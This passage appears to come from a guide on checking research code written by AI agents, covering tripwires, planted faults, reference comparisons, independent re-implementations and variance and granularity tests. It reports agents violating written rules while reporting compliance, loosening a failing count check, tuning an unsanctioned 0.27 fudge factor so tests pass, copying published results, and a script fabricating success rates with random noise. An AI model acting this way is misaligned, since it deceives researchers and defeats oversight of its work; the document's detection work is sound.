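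Each of these rules could have been a tripwire. A group can deny the agent's account permission to read the reserved recordings until a person releases them, so that any earlier attempt to read them ends in an error. It can also keep the segment boundaries in one approved file and halt any analysis whose boundaries differ from it. Meiklejohn writes, "A natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard. It cannot enforce one." His account shows that an agent can write a rule into its plan, violate it in the code and report compliance without triggering an error. Because the account covers one person's project and has no comparison group, it can't show how often agents break written rules.

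### Checks that never run

A tripwire is most deceptive when it is in the code and reported as passed but has never tested anything. Dip and colleagues had a working check that the agents ignored, whereas a check that never runs raises no alarm at all.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is a developer's account of 22 silent failures over eight weeks in an assistant system that runs scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries and messages. The system had more than 800 automatic checks, each stored as a snippet of code in a configuration file. The program that ran the checks read the snippet from a particular field, but 67 checks had theirs in a field with a different name. For months, the program executed an empty string for each of these 67 checks and recorded a pass, because an empty string raises no error.

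Another fault in the same system hid checks that crashed. The program that summarised the results counted only checks with the status "fail". A crashed check had the status "error", so the program left it out and reported that all conditions held. Wu also mentions checks that searched the code for a required phrase and found it in their own text. These accounts concern one system, and its developer wrote them with help from an AI model. But the faults are ordinary programming mistakes that would have the same effect in research code.

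An easy mistake in Python is to put parentheses around both the condition and the message of an assertion. The statement `assert (len(starts) == 2000, "wrong number of records")` passes for any number of records, because the parentheses turn the condition and the message into a tuple, and Python treats any non-empty tuple as true. Recent versions of Python print a warning, but it can easily go unnoticed in the output of a long run.

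An agent may also disable a check while repairing something else. Suppose the controller study halts with "expected 2,000 start conditions, found 1600", and the agent's task is to make the script run. The quickest repair is to change 2,000 to 1,600. The agent might add a comment about data cleaning, and the next run would pass. It could also turn the halt into a printed warning, or move the check into a function that nothing calls. No study has measured how often this happens in research code, but GPT-5 made the same kind of repair in Twiss's small experiment. The change is hard to see in the final output because the log shows that the number of records matches the expected number.

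### Testing the tripwires

Wu found the 67 empty checks through a practice he calls sabotage validation, which also works for research code. Whenever he added a check, he created the fault it was meant to catch to see whether the check fired. One new check did not fire, and when he traced the reason, he found the misnamed field.

Start by planting a known fault in a copy of the data or the code. For the controller study, the group might plant these:

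| Planted fault | Check that should fire |
|---|---|
| Change one value in the start-condition file | File hash |
| Make the loader drop records without a speed | Count of 2,000 |
| Return a saved controller instead of training | Minimum training time |
| Train on ten of the recorded start conditions | Overlap with test data |
| Replace one result row with a copy of another | Comparison with the planned rows |
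| Set one success value to 0.5 | Success values of 0 or 1 |
| Fill missing speeds with the record's position in the file | None so far |

In the last row, every check passes on invented speeds because the file is the right one and the loader returns 2,000 records. The group needs another tripwire, such as one that counts blank speeds in the original file before the loader reads it. Planting a fault to find a gap like this takes a few minutes.

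Next, confirm that the right check fires. A damaged file may halt the program for an unrelated reason, such as a missing column, and it would be easy to mistake that for a success. The test should therefore look for the expected message:

```python
def must_fire(check, damaged, expected_text):
    try:
        check(damaged)
    except Tripwire as alarm:
        if expected_text in str(alarm):
            return
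    raise SystemExit(f"{check.__name__} missed a planted fault")
```

The group then removes the fault and confirms that the check passes, because a check that always fires is also useless, and people soon switch it off. The group should repeat the whole test after any change to the checks or to the program that runs them. Before each long run, a script can do this in seconds on a small data set.

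The agent should not be able to change the checks. In the controller study, the agent can supply the functions that load the data, train a controller and run an episode. The group keeps the main loop, the checks and the expected values in separate files that the agent's account can read but not change. If the agent concludes that 1,600 is the right number, it can report that and a person can decide. Checks on finished files, such as those on the 4,000 result rows, should run as a separate program after the agent's code has ended, and the step that builds the table should start only if that program succeeds. This is less convenient, because a person has to fix any mistake in a check.

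Finally, the record of each run should include how many checks ran as well as how many passed. In the code above, the loading step calls `require` twice, each of the 20 training runs calls it three times, and the results step calls it twice. If each call writes one line to a log, a complete run leaves 64 lines. If the agent rewrites the loop to train each controller only once, every check might still pass, but the log would contain ten lines. The expected total has to come from the plan, and a check that crashes must count as a failure.

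Planted faults test only the checks that someone thought of writing. Wu reviewed 15 of his incidents and found none that the checks already in place could have fully caught. This is weak evidence by itself, because his collection includes only incidents that got past the automatic checks. In 12 of the 15 cases, however, no existing check addressed that kind of condition. He added new checks after each incident, and he judged that these would at least partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases.

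## Comparing the output with known answers and second implementations

A tripwire tests one condition that someone anticipated. Comparing the output with a reference answer, a value known independently of the code, can also expose faults that nobody foresaw, because any fault that changes the output enough will show. Research code is written to find numbers that nobody knows yet, so researchers usually run it first on a related problem whose answer they know.

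### Sources of reference answers

An established program gives the most detailed reference. If the controller group's agent rewrites the simulator to make it faster, the group can run the old and new versions from the same starting state with the same controller and compare the machine's position at every time step. The first step at which they differ shows roughly where the fault is.

Without such a program, the group can simplify the problem until the answer is obvious or has an exact formula. A machine that starts at rest on its target with the motor off should stay there, so every episode should succeed. A controller that sends no commands should fail whenever it starts far from the target. These limiting cases take a few minutes to set up, but each checks only part of the code, so a fault in how the simulator treats heavy loads won't appear in a test without a load.

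Conserved quantities can be used to check a solution even when no formula describes the motion. With the motor and friction switched off, the machine's total energy must stay constant. *When LLMs Solve ODEs* tests this check on language models' numerical solutions to equations of motion. The check caught solutions that went catastrophically wrong but missed phase drift, in which a motion keeps the right energy but runs early or late. A solution in which the machine never leaves its starting position can also pass, because its energy stays constant. The paper's second check tests whether the equations lead from each state to the next. For all six models, this check ranked solutions by their true error fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99.

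A published result can serve as a reference for the baseline. Suppose the baseline's developers reported a mean success rate of 79% over ten training seeds. If rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, each ten-seed mean has a standard error of 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, and two correct studies could easily differ by 3.5 points. The comparison would expose the half-trained baseline, which scored 71%, but not a fault that lowers the success rate by 2 points.

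The group can also test the step that turns episodes into a table by running it on data with a known effect. It can write a file of 4,000 invented rows in which the new controller succeeds in 1,680 of 2,000 episodes and the baseline in 1,580. The analysis must then return exactly 84% and 79%. If the seeds have different known rates, the file also tests the standard deviation. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, divides by the number of seeds by default, while pandas divides by one less, so with ten seeds a standard deviation of 4.0 in pandas is 3.8 in NumPy. The file belongs in a separate folder, where no silent fallback can load it.

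### Setting the tolerance

Outside such exact cases, a correct program differs slightly from its reference, so the group has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept. This tolerance has to be at least as large as the method's numerical error, or it would reject correct code, and no larger than the smallest effect that matters.

Take a machine that starts from rest under a constant push, without friction. After time t, its exact position is ½at², where a is the acceleration. The simplest simulation method, named after Euler, moves the machine forward in steps of length h, each at the speed it had when the step began. The simulated machine therefore falls behind the real one by

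error = ½ a h t

With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and steps of 0.01 seconds, the error after 10 seconds should be 0.1 metres, out of 100 metres travelled. A difference of 0.3 metres would indicate a fault, even though the two curves would look the same on a plot. Halving the step should halve the error. If the error stays the same, it comes from something other than the step size, such as a wrong constant.

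Whether an error of 10 centimetres matters depends on the question. Suppose an episode succeeds if the machine stops within half a metre of its target, and trial runs show that about 1% of episodes end within a centimetre of that limit. An error of one centimetre could then shift the success rate by up to about one percentage point. The group expects the controllers to differ by 5 points and decides that simulator error may account for at most half a point. The position error can therefore be at most half a centimetre, which requires steps of 0.0005 seconds according to the formula. The formula only covers the simplified machine, so the group should also repeat a few hundred real episodes at half the step size and count how many outcomes change.

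A percentage tolerance works badly where the reference passes through zero, because dividing by a value near zero makes a harmless difference look enormous. The check below, which uses the `require` function from the tripwires, therefore has both a relative and an absolute tolerance.

```python
def compare(name, ours, reference, relative, absolute):
    require(ours.shape == reference.shape and ours.size > 0,
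            f"{name}: values missing")
    error = np.abs(ours - reference)
    within = error <= absolute + relative * np.abs(reference)
    require(within.all(),
            f"{name}: {(~within).sum()} of {within.size} values outside tolerance")
```

Each quantity needs its own absolute tolerance. By default, NumPy's `np.allclose` accepts absolute differences of up to 0.00000001, so it treats two values near a billionth as equal even if one is five times the other.

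### A figure that was nearly right

A difference that looks small on a plot can exceed both limits. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) asked an agent to analyse the water balance of large river basins. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, the agent produced a polished figure whose values were within a few per cent of the reference, close enough to look right by eye. But its code had left out the weighting by land fraction, the share of each grid cell that is land. The agent had a description of the data, and its script located the variable for cell area, but nothing forced it to use either.

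An invented basin shows how such an error stays small. It has 90 inland cells with a runoff of 1.0 millimetres per day, and ten coastal cells, each half sea, with 1.6. The plain average is 1.06 and the weighted average is 1.03. This 3% gap is millions of times larger than the rounding error in such a sum, and it affects the water balance. If precipitation is 3.00 and evaporation is 1.90, the water left to be stored in the basin is 0.07 with the correct runoff and 0.04 with the wrong one.

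Zhou and colleagues also restricted the same language models to assembling each analysis from a catalogue of tools that experts had already checked. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. However, the benchmark had only seven tasks. Since 82% of seven is not a whole number, the percentages must pool several attempts at the same tasks, which provide little evidence about performance on other tasks. Even if a system solved six of seven tasks drawn at random, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from about 42% to nearly 100%.

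The grading may also have widened the gap. A result had to match the reference bit for bit, and correct code can fail that test by adding the same numbers in a different order. The study is good evidence that validated tools can prevent mistakes like the missing weights, but not of how large the gain would be elsewhere. The tools help only with analyses that someone has already built and checked.

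### Building against a reference program

An agent can check its code against a reference throughout its work instead of only at the end. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and lacked the expertise to write the solver in a reasonable time. The agent worked for a few days and continually tested its code against CLASS, an established solver.

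Mishra-Sharma set a target of agreement with CLASS to within 0.1%, because CLASS and CAMB, the other standard solver, typically agree to about that level. This is a sensible way to set a tolerance, since cosmologists already accept results from either program, but it doesn't account for errors the two share.

The finished solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its outputs, which was less accurate than the target. Mishra-Sharma says it is not accurate enough in every regime for production use. For a while, the agent tested its code at only one set of cosmological parameters, which left many faults undetected. It also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

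*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a much fuller record of which faults a reference program can expose. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, over 12 working days and 57 sessions. Claude Code wrote CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of code that predict how galaxies cluster. The reference was CLASS-PT, an established program written in C. The agent had the tests before it wrote the code, and it could compare intermediate quantities as well as final results with those from CLASS-PT. Written rules required tests at several sets of cosmological parameters and banned "fudge factors" (corrections tuned to make a test pass).

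CLAX-PT produces nine spectra, which are curves that give the strength of clustering at each scale. Three describe clustering in real space. The other six account for how galaxies' own motions distort the distances astronomers infer. These six come in three types, which describe how clustering varies with direction. The table gives the final differences from CLASS-PT at one standard set of parameters.

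| Output | Largest difference | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real-space spectra | 0.31% | 0.04% |
| Monopole (average over directions) | 0.59% | 0.40% |
| Quadrupole (simplest variation with direction) | 0.89% | 0.50% |
| Hexadecapole (finer variation with direction) | 1.43% | 0.37% |

The hexadecapole crosses zero, so Nguyen divided its differences by the curve's largest value. The largest difference, 1.43%, is somewhat above the accuracy of about 1% that the paper gives for the whole program.

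### What the reference tests caught and missed

Nguyen documented 15 problems during development, ten of which the agent resolved without help. These ten included storing a matrix in the wrong order and spacing a grid evenly where the method needed logarithmic spacing. In each case a test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent compared intermediate values until it found where the two programs' results diverged.

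The agent resolved two more after Nguyen noticed that values were the wrong size. One involved an unwanted factor of h³, where h is the rescaled Hubble constant, about 0.67, so the affected values were too small by a factor of about three. Comparing the shapes of the curves had not revealed this error, because multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't change its shape.

The remaining three problems needed a physicist. By about session 24, the real-space spectra matched the reference, but the other six were wrong by 8% to 86%. The agent spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each change that improved one curve made another worse.

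The structure of the code could not represent the physics. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, and large-scale motions blur this feature. The agent's code applied the same blurring in every direction, but the correct amount depends on the angle to the line of sight:

Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²

Σ² is the strength of the blurring, μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, and f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows. The two σ² terms don't depend on the angle. At right angles to the line of sight, μ is 0 and the blurring is σ_v². Along the line of sight, μ is 1 and the blurring is (1 + f)²σ_v², which is about three times as strong if f is 0.7, so a formula without μ can't give both values, whatever its coefficients.

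Nguyen first asked the agent to reconsider whether its design could represent the physics, without naming any specific effect. The agent reaffirmed its design. Once Nguyen mentioned blurring that depends on direction, the agent rewrote the calculation in a single session, and the errors fell to 1–2%. At the start of the project, the agent had surveyed the part of CLASS-PT that contains this calculation, but chose to copy a simpler part.

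Two curves were still slightly outside the tolerance. The agent introduced a correction factor, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1% of the reference. It committed this change with every test passing. But the factor appears nowhere in CLASS-PT and has no derivation in the theory. Nguyen asked what it stood for. Setting it to 0 raised the real-space errors above 1%, which showed that the factor was compensating for a defect elsewhere. Within an hour, three lines of code with the correct directional formula had replaced it, and all nine spectra passed without a tuned number. Nguyen counts the redesign, the rejection of the factor and the discovery of the correct formula as the three human contributions.

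The tests could not expose the factor because the agent had fitted the code to the reference. Reference values used to tune a constant no longer test the program. A research group can guard against this by withholding from the agent some reference answers at other parameter values. It can also require a derivation or a source for every new constant. CLAX-PT had tests at several parameter sets from the start, but the factor was found another way. Nguyen argues that the factor would have given wrong predictions for other cosmologies, but does not measure the size of the error.

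The tally of ten, two and three is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists 11 events as the agent's own work, including the introduction of the 0.27, and gives a different pair of faults as the ones Nguyen helped with. Nguyen accepts any total from 13 to 15 and relied partly on memory for who had proposed each fix. This was a single project, and its supervisor stepped in only when the agent was stuck. It shows that a program can match its reference for the wrong reason, but not how often this happens.

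### A second implementation

Where no established program exists, a second implementation can take its place. Another agent writes its own code for the analysis from the same data and the written method, and the group compares the two outputs. The second agent must not see the first one's code or results. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials, agents with access to the published results often copied them.

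For the main study, Kohler and colleagues chose 48 papers from economics and political science that human reviewers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted a description of each paper's method, and the pipeline blanked the numbers in the paper's tables. The agents received the description, the empty tables and the data, and wrote Python programs to fill in the cells. One audit scanned the file paths and web addresses that the agents had opened, and another looked for results typed in as constants.

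The comparison then ran cell by cell over 222 tables with 14,214 cells, of which 5,149 were regression coefficients, the estimated sizes of effects. The best combination was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source agent program. Of the coefficients it produced, 91% had the same sign as the original, while always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. To compare sizes, Kohler and colleagues calculated

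d = |reproduced − original| / SE

where SE is the standard error of the original coefficient. For the best agent, d was below 1.96 for over 80% of coefficients. Both percentages leave out the coefficients it failed to produce, about 14% of the total.

This measure roughly indicates whether a reader would draw a similar conclusion, but it is far too loose for checking code. The standard error describes how much an estimate might change with a new sample. Here the data are the same, so a faithful program should match the published value to the last printed digit. If the paper gives an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, any value from 0.11 to 0.89 has a d below 1.96. By the stricter standard, the strongest agents matched a little over 40% of the coefficients they produced.

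### What disagreement means

When two programs disagree, either may be correct. Kohler and colleagues had a language model trace the larger discrepancies to their causes. It attributed the largest share to the papers, whose descriptions were incomplete or contradicted the original code, and the next largest to the agents. One paper did not say how its data coded political parties, and Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats when the correct code was 200. These attributions are only a rough guide, because human checkers confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they reviewed.

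The controller study could run into the same problem. Suppose the plan defines a successful episode as one in which the machine "reaches the target". One agent counts any episode in which the machine touches the target, and another requires it to stop there. They report success rates of 84% and 77% for the new controller, though neither has made a coding mistake. The difference shows that the definition is incomplete, and the group should fix it before publishing either number.

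The agent can introduce variation beyond any variation between seeds of one program. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 of the papers. More than 80% of tables kept the same accuracy grade or moved by one step. But when the team compared the same coefficient across runs, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. A single re-implementation may therefore disagree with the first result only because the agent made a different choice. Several re-implementations give a better idea of which choices matter, though the most common answer isn't necessarily the right one.

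To find the cause of a disagreement, the group should remove chance from the comparison. Two programs may draw different random numbers even from the same seed, especially if they use different languages or libraries. The group can save the start conditions drawn for the 200 episodes, along with one trained controller, and give both to each program. The two programs should then agree on the number of records loaded, the outcome of each episode and the final rate. If they don't, the group can start looking for the cause at the first value that differs.

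### When two implementations share an error

Agreement is strong evidence only if the two programs would not make the same mistake. Suppose each fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. If both failures come from the same misunderstanding, the programs fail together on one input in 1,000, and the second program adds no protection.

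John Knight and Nancy Leveson used human programmers in 1986 to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-launch decision program without communicating. Every version passed 200 preliminary tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

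Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 preliminary tests. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail on about 115 of a million inputs, but this happened on 429. Using different languages (Python, Rust and Pascal) did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

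The most common shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit into a circle of radius 6.

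Majority voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, mean failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the failures behind the 387 figure, and a vote easily removes such an outlier. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured shared failures more broadly, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

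E = F₁F₂ / T

If two programs each fail three of ten tests, the number of shared failures expected under independence, E, is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, their overlap is three standard deviations above E. On ordinary tests, the overlap between pairs in the study averaged 2.0 standard deviations above expectation, and 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.4 standard deviations.

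Some of this overlap would occur even without shared misunderstandings. The formula treats all tests as equally difficult, but two unrelated programs will both tend to fail the hardest ones. The cause of the overlap makes little difference to someone relying on the comparison, because the programs fail together either way. The percentages may not apply to current agents writing research code, because the problems were short programming-contest tasks and some of the models were old.

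Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, while groups of programs from a mix of models achieved 44%. Varying the prompts had almost no effect, even when one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A research team that plans only one re-implementation should therefore have a different model write it, preferably one from another company.

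Voting studies count any shared failure, but a research group is misled only when two programs return the same wrong number. Two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same success rate to several digits, so close agreement makes such mistakes unlikely, but it does little to rule out a mistaken assumption that both programs share. In the controller study, both agents might drop the 400 records without a speed, because dropping incomplete rows is common in data analysis, and both would then report a success rate of about 90%. Running both programs on a file of ten records, two of them incomplete, and comparing the results with a success rate worked out by hand would expose the mistake.

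## Variance and granularity tests for simulated results

An evaluation script can report a success rate without running any episodes. This seems to have happened in submission 220 to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors. The submission defined the success rate as the share of episodes that reach the goal within the step limit, and reported a rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for its method, BiCA. *FABSCORE*, an audit by Chen, Zhao and colleagues that reads and re-runs the code behind papers, found that the script set a base rate of 0.85 and added normally distributed random noise.

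Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, describe what appears to be the same work, with the same method name, figure and definition. An AI that can see only part of a small grid moves through its obstacles, while a simulated human who sees the whole map sends it hints. According to their AI-use statement, GPT and Claude drafted most of the code prototypes, and human researchers reviewed, debugged and validated all the code.

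In a real experiment, the number of episodes sets a minimum for how much success rates vary between runs and limits the values a rate can take. A variance test checks whether results vary across runs as much as the stated procedure implies, and a granularity test checks whether the procedure could have produced the reported values. Both tests need only the numbers and a description of the procedure, so a reader can apply them without access to the code, even to a result such as 85.5 ± 4.5% that doesn't look odd.

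### The least that independent episodes can scatter

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the probability of success. The outcome is then 1 − p above its average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent episodes add up, so the number of successes in n episodes has a variance of np(1 − p). The success rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard deviation is the square root of the result:

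SD = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a controller that succeeds 85% of the time, the success rate measured over 200 episodes per seed has a standard deviation of √(0.1275/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. Chance differences between episodes would produce this scatter even if all ten training runs produced exactly the same controller.

Suppose the agent reports ten success rates for the new controller with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. To find out how unlikely this is, the group can compute

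χ² = (k − 1)s²/σ²

where k is the number of seeds, s is the observed standard deviation and σ is the floor of 2.5 points. Here the statistic is about 0.35. If the rates scatter exactly as much as the floor requires, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 9. The probability of a value of 0.35 or less is about 7 in a million.

The idea is much older than AI-written code. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher used chi-square tests to argue that Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants matched his theory too closely to be the result of chance. The test now takes a few lines of Python:

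```python
def scatter_probability(rates, episodes):
    k, p = len(rates), np.mean(rates)
    floor = p * (1 - p) / episodes
    return chi2.cdf((k - 1) * np.var(rates, ddof=1) / floor, k - 1)
```

The chi-square distribution is a good approximation here because success rates over 200 episodes nearly follow a bell curve. It becomes unreliable with very few episodes or with rates close to 0% or 100%. In those cases, the group can simulate the experiment many thousands of times, with each episode succeeding with probability p, and count how often the simulated rates vary as little as the reported ones.

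### What raises the scatter and what lowers it

Training gives each seed a slightly different controller. If the true success rates of these controllers have a standard deviation of τ, the measured rates have a variance of

p(1 − p)/n + τ²(1 − 1/n)

The second term can't be negative, so real differences between seeds can only raise the scatter above the floor. With a τ of 3.1 points, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, the value assumed in earlier examples. Results like these would fall below the 1% threshold of the variance test only about three times in 10,000. Too much scatter isn't a sign of simulation, since the training may be unstable.

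By the same reasoning, the test misses one of the shortcuts described earlier. If the agent trains the controller once and tests it under ten seeds, the rates should have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is the floor. A group that knew from earlier work to expect 4 points could test against that value instead. But ten correct training runs would still give a standard deviation of 2.5 points or less about 6% of the time, so a result that low would be weak evidence of the shortcut. Checking against the minimum training time catches it far more reliably.

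Results from some sound procedures scatter less than the formula requires, because the formula assumes that every episode draws its own start condition. Suppose all ten seeds use the same list of 200 conditions, of which 160 are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and 40 are hard, with a 45% chance. The mean is still 85%, but the number of hard starts no longer varies from seed to seed, so the floor drops from 2.5 to 2.1 points. If a controller always succeeds from 170 of the conditions and always fails from the other 30, repeated tests of it give exactly 85% each time. Language model benchmarks often use a fixed list too, with every run answering the same questions.

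Shared random numbers can also have this effect. Researchers often give two controllers the same start conditions so that neither gets an easier test, which makes the difference between them less noisy. This is good practice, and it doesn't reduce the scatter between seeds as long as each seed has new conditions. But if the code resets the random-number generator before every test, all ten seeds get the same 200 conditions, and the formula no longer applies.

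With a fixed list, the group can estimate the right floor from the 4,000 result rows. It calculates the share of seeds that succeeded, f, for each start condition and replaces p(1 − p) with the average of f(1 − f) over the 200 conditions. It should also multiply that average by 10/9, because estimating f from just ten seeds slightly understates the variance.

The ± sign can also cause false alarms because it has several meanings. For the same sound experiment at the floor, the standard deviation across seeds is 2.5 points, but the standard error of the ten-seed mean is 2.5/√10, or 0.8 points. Someone who takes the 0.8 in "85.0 ± 0.8%" for a standard deviation would calculate a probability of about 4 in 10,000 for a spread that small and suspect an ordinary result.

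### Which values a success rate can take

A seed with 200 episodes has a whole number of successes, so its success rate must be a multiple of 1/200, or 0.005. The mean of ten such rates is a multiple of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. If the results file gives the mean as 0.8537, something is wrong, because 1,707 successes would give 0.8535 and 1,708 would give 0.8540.

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this observation into a method for checking psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The tester multiplies the reported mean by the number of observations, rounds the product to the nearest whole number, divides that by the number of observations and checks whether the result matches the reported mean. For example, a paper might report that 29.1% of 847 participants agreed with a statement. The product is about 246.5, but 246 people make up 29.0%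 and 247 make up 29.2%, so no number of people gives 29.1%.

```python
def possible(value, observations, decimals):
    nearest = round(value * observations) / observations
    return abs(nearest - value) <= 0.5 * 10 ** -decimals + 1e-12
```

The test cannot detect impossible means when the rounding is too coarse. A mean reported to D decimal places can have 10^D different endings, and the test can rule some of them out only if there are fewer observations than endings. A percentage with one decimal place is equivalent to a fraction with three, so the limit is 1,000 observations. A mean over 2,000 episodes exceeds that limit, so rounding 0.8537 to 85.4% in a table hides the problem. The group should therefore run the test on the unrounded results file.

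The rates for each seed are even more useful than the mean. Only one in five three-decimal values is a multiple of 0.005. If a script adds normal noise to 0.85 and saves ten rates to three decimals, the chance that all ten are multiples of 0.005 is about one in 10 million. This test would catch a script like the one behind submission 220 if it saved each seed's rate to three decimals, even if the amount of noise were realistic.

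Impossible values also reveal honest mistakes. Suppose the simulator crashes in three of a seed's 200 episodes and the code leaves them out of the average. With 168 successes in the remaining 197, the rate is 0.853, which 200 episodes cannot produce. The rate is a real measurement, but the stated episode count is wrong, and the three missing episodes may have been failures.

Brown and Heathers found many such mistakes in human work. They could test means in 71 of 260 recent psychology articles, and 36 of the 71 contained at least one mean that didn't fit its sample size. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and obtained data or enough information for nine, all of which had real reporting errors. The causes included wrong sample sizes, missing answers, copying mistakes and a spreadsheet formula that averaged the wrong cells. One author had rounded twice, turning 8.4448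 into 8.445 and then 8.45. In another case, Brown and Heathers had misread how a measure was built. An impossible mean therefore shows that the report contains an error or that the tester has misunderstood it, but not what happened.

Reported standard deviations can also be impossible, and the *GRIMMER* functions in the R package scrutiny check them against the mean and sample size. Suppose the ten seeds in the controller study average exactly 170 successes. Each seed's deviation from 170 is a whole number, and the ten deviations add up to zero. Since a whole number and its square are either both even or both odd, the sum of the squared deviations must be even. The standard deviation in successes is the square root of one-ninth of this sum. Converted to percentage points, it is 0.47 for a sum of 8 and 0.53 for a sum of 10, so a reported value of 0.50 is impossible.

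A value of exactly 0.50 points is impossible if the code divides by nine, but NumPy's default divides by ten, and a sum of 10 then gives that value. The group should check which formula the code used before treating the value as an anomaly.

### Repeated results and similar standard deviations

Some repeated numbers are normal in simulated results. If two seeds each run 200 independent episodes with a true success rate of 85%, they have about a 6% chance of getting the same number of successes. Ten seeds form 45 pairs, so two or three pairs should match by chance, but the probability that all ten seeds match is less than one in 10 billion.

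Comparing seeds episode by episode gives a much clearer answer than comparing their success rates. Two seeds might both have 170 successes, but those successes should not occur in exactly the same episodes.

```python
ordered = results.sort_values("episode")
outcomes = ordered.groupby(["controller", "seed"])["success"].apply(tuple)
require(not outcomes.duplicated().any(),
        "two runs have identical outcomes in all 200 episodes")
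```

The most common innocent reason for identical outcomes is that the seed never reached the code that uses it, so the program repeats one run ten times and reports a standard deviation of zero. The check also catches results that the code copied from the baseline to the new controller. It doesn't work for controllers that almost always succeed, since two runs of 200 successes are identical even when the code is correct. It also doesn't apply to deterministic tests on a fixed list of conditions.

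Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of published research, describes inexact copies in the data from two psychology experiments, which asked 25 and 24 people to estimate the size of a coin. Sorted from smallest to largest, the estimates from the two experiments were almost identical. A test for exact duplicates would miss this, so a checker needs to know how closely two independent samples normally agree.

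Standard deviations should also differ from one condition to the next, because each is an estimate from a small number of runs. For rates that roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of a standard deviation is

SE(s) ≈ σ/√(2(k − 1))

where σ is the true standard deviation. With ten seeds and a σ of 4 points, it is 4/√18, or about 0.9 points. Suppose the group tests six controllers and the table gives standard deviations of 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. These values vary by only 0.09 points, a tenth of what chance should produce. Even if all six controllers had exactly the same true scatter, such close agreement would occur only about twice in 100,000 experiments, with some uncertainty because of the rounding.

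*Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) applied this kind of test to a psychology paper about physical height and kindness. In one experiment, participants stood on a stage, in an orchestra pit or at ground level and poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The mean amounts ranged from about 40 to 86 grams, but the standard deviations were 25.1, 24.6 and 25.7. With 15 people in each group, each standard deviation should have had a sampling error of about 4.6 grams.

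Simonsohn simulated this experiment 100,000 times, assuming that all three groups had the same true standard deviation. This assumption favours the paper, because any real difference between the groups would have made the reported values less similar. Only 1.3% of the simulations gave standard deviations as close together as the published ones. He considered this too weak to justify serious suspicion, but when he combined three experiments from the paper, the figure fell to 0.015%.

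This test works best on made-up standard deviations. An agent that types "± 4.0" into each row of a table would fail it, but a script that draws ten noisy rates for each controller and calculates their standard deviation would pass, because standard deviations from real random draws vary by the right amount.

Such a script may leave another trace if it adds the same noise everywhere. The floor depends on the success rate. With 200 episodes, it is 2.5 points at 85% but 3.5 points at 50%, where the outcome of each episode is least certain. Noise of 2.5 points would therefore suit an easy task but be too small for a hard one. With ten seeds, one hard task isn't enough to show this, because the χ² statistic would be around 4.5, and sound results go that low about 12% of the time. But the statistics of independent tasks can be added, along with their degrees of freedom. Four such tasks would give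 a total of about 18 on 36 degrees of freedom, and sound results go that low only about 0.5% of the time.

### Simulated results that pass

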